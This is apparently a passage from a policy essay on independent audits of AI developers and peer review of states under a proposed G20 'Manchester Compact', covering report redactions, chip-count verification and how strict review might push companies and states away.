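Arguments about secrecy are most likely in May. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the British MP Liam Byrne told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe. A company can have good reasons for redactions, but readers cannot judge those reasons without knowing what they are. The contract could let the company remove secrets but not findings. The published report would mark each removal, with the general reason for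 it and whether it affected the conclusions.

In this example, the public report would state that the company had left one model off its inventory and had let it use the internet without recording any safeguards. It would also state that the auditor could not examine work for one government customer, which used 4 per cent of the computing. Readers would then know what the audit had left out, which Desai considers essential to keep customers from mistaking a narrow audit for a general endorsement.

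In December the auditor finds that the team now records its safeguards, but that the share of the company's computing used for unreleased models has risen from 30 to 45 per cent since January. The company may simply be preparing a large release. The auditor would examine more of the work on unreleased models in the next cycle and compare the increase with the trend at the other five companies.

AI is developing so fast that a year is a long time between tests. Desai describes a new scheme from the American accountants' body AICPA and its partner AIUC that retests AI agents every quarter. An auditor could also retest the riskiest models every quarter and leave the full inventory until December.

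### One review cycle under the Manchester Compact

Britain, which will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI that year. It has not yet published a draft, but *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. The public should be able to trust that AI does good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

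Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that the experts might work inside AI companies, which would go further than the accord's audits. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency. However, the institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

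All four aims are mainly about developers, and none provides a way to check whether a government has made its developers comply or whether its own agencies follow the same rules. The G20 could not do the checking because it has no inspectors or permanent staff. An international network of government AI institutes might help, and it has already agreed on its first guidance for testing models. But China is not one of its ten members, which are listed in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

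Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. That will be difficult. In October President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with President Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

Suppose leaders nevertheless adopt the compact at their Manchester summit on 27 and 28 November 2027 (Cabinet Office, *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit*, 2026) and agree to review one another. Each state would begin by declaring, by March 2028, its large data centres, the developers that use them, the officials who oversee those developers and any work it exempts.

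Imagine a state that declares 500,000 advanced chips. Other governments estimate from chip sales, trade records, satellite images and electricity use that it has 600,000, give or take 50,000. These methods don't require the state's help, and Harack and colleagues think they can reveal the broad shape of a country's investment in computing. The state replies that another 80,000 chips are at military sites, which it will not open. The remaining gap of 20,000 is smaller than the error in the estimate, so reviewers cannot clear the state or accuse it.

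In the summer, a team from other countries would visit with the host country's consent. Britain and Canada are already exploring staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Allies are unlikely to be each other's harshest critics, so a rival country should choose at least one member of the team.

The team would mostly check the state's own supervision. It would choose several company audits by lottery and ask what officials did about the findings. This would expose fewer secrets than entering data centres. But a government and its leading developer may both want to hide the same problem, so the team should also trace a few findings back to the original records.

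The team would publish its report that autumn, together with the state's reply. For each commitment, the team would state whether it had confirmed compliance, found a breach, been unable to tell or been refused access. In this case it might confirm that developers report incidents, find that nobody checks unreleased models, and record that the state refused access to 80,000 chips. A different team would review those points again a year later. If the state had done nothing, other members could hold back benefits such as chip exports, but they could not force it to act.

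Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain is putting international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law. Britain might therefore find its own review awkward, because reviewers could ask how it would make a reluctant developer cooperate.

### If strict review drives parties away

A regime this demanding might lead companies and states to promise less, leave or refuse to join. The two-area model gives a rough estimate of how many departures would cancel out the benefit. In the model, a company commits 7.33 violations under light review, 5.67 under narrow review and 4 under a check on an input that both areas need. Six signatories would therefore commit 34 violations in total under narrow review and 24 under the input check. If three of the six left the input check and returned to light review, the total would rise to 34, the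 same as if all six had accepted narrow review.

With these invented numbers, strict review is worthwhile if fewer than half of the companies leave. In practice the threshold is probably lower, because the companies with the most to hide have the most reason to leave.

Some evidence supports the objection. Microsoft and Amazon did not join the accord, although Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch where the others agreed on it, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Two months later, Microsoft signed the much vaguer Dumfries House Principles. Either company may have had other reasons for staying out of the accord.

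SB 53 creates a similar incentive by fining developers for breaking their own safety frameworks, which gives their lawyers a reason to make the frameworks less specific. But developers also weaken their pledges because of competition. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to allow weaker requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, and more lenient reviews would not have removed that competitive pressure.

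One reply to the objection is to set the same minimum pledge for everyone. A company could promise more but not less, so it could not escape scrutiny by drafting its pledge carefully. For both companies and states, the minimum might be to declare large models whether or not they are released, report serious incidents and admit an independent reviewer. But the parties under review usually help to write the minimum. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted the White House accord and told reporters that it was one "the whole industry could come to". A text that everyone will sign may require little beyond what they were already doing.

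An agreement can also give members something that outsiders cannot have. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may not trade the chemicals on its two strictest schedules with non-members, so a state that stays out loses suppliers and customers. For AI, Baker and colleagues suggest that reliable checks on how buyers use chips could replace some blanket export bans. A state that accepted the checks could then buy chips it cannot buy now. For companies, the benefit might be access to government contracts. Access to chips will do less to persuade a state that makes its own, and all these benefits also give a violator a reason to stay in and cheat.

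The rules can also make leaving less useful. In February 2018 the International Criminal Court's prosecutor began examining killings in the Philippines' war on drugs, and a month later President Rodrigo Duterte announced that the country would leave the court. The withdrawal took effect in 2019, but the court kept its authority over crimes committed while the Philippines was a member. In 2025 Philippine police arrested Duterte and sent him to The Hague. An AI auditor's contract could similarly let the auditor keep using records from a company's time in the accord, and publish findings about them, after the company leaves.

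Finally, reviewers can publish refusals to be reviewed. In January 2013 Israel became the first state to miss its own Universal Periodic Review. The Human Rights Council recorded the absence and rescheduled the review, and Israel attended that October. The United States stayed away from its review in November 2025. Publishing a refusal will probably put more pressure on a company that needs customers and insurers than on a state as powerful as the United States.
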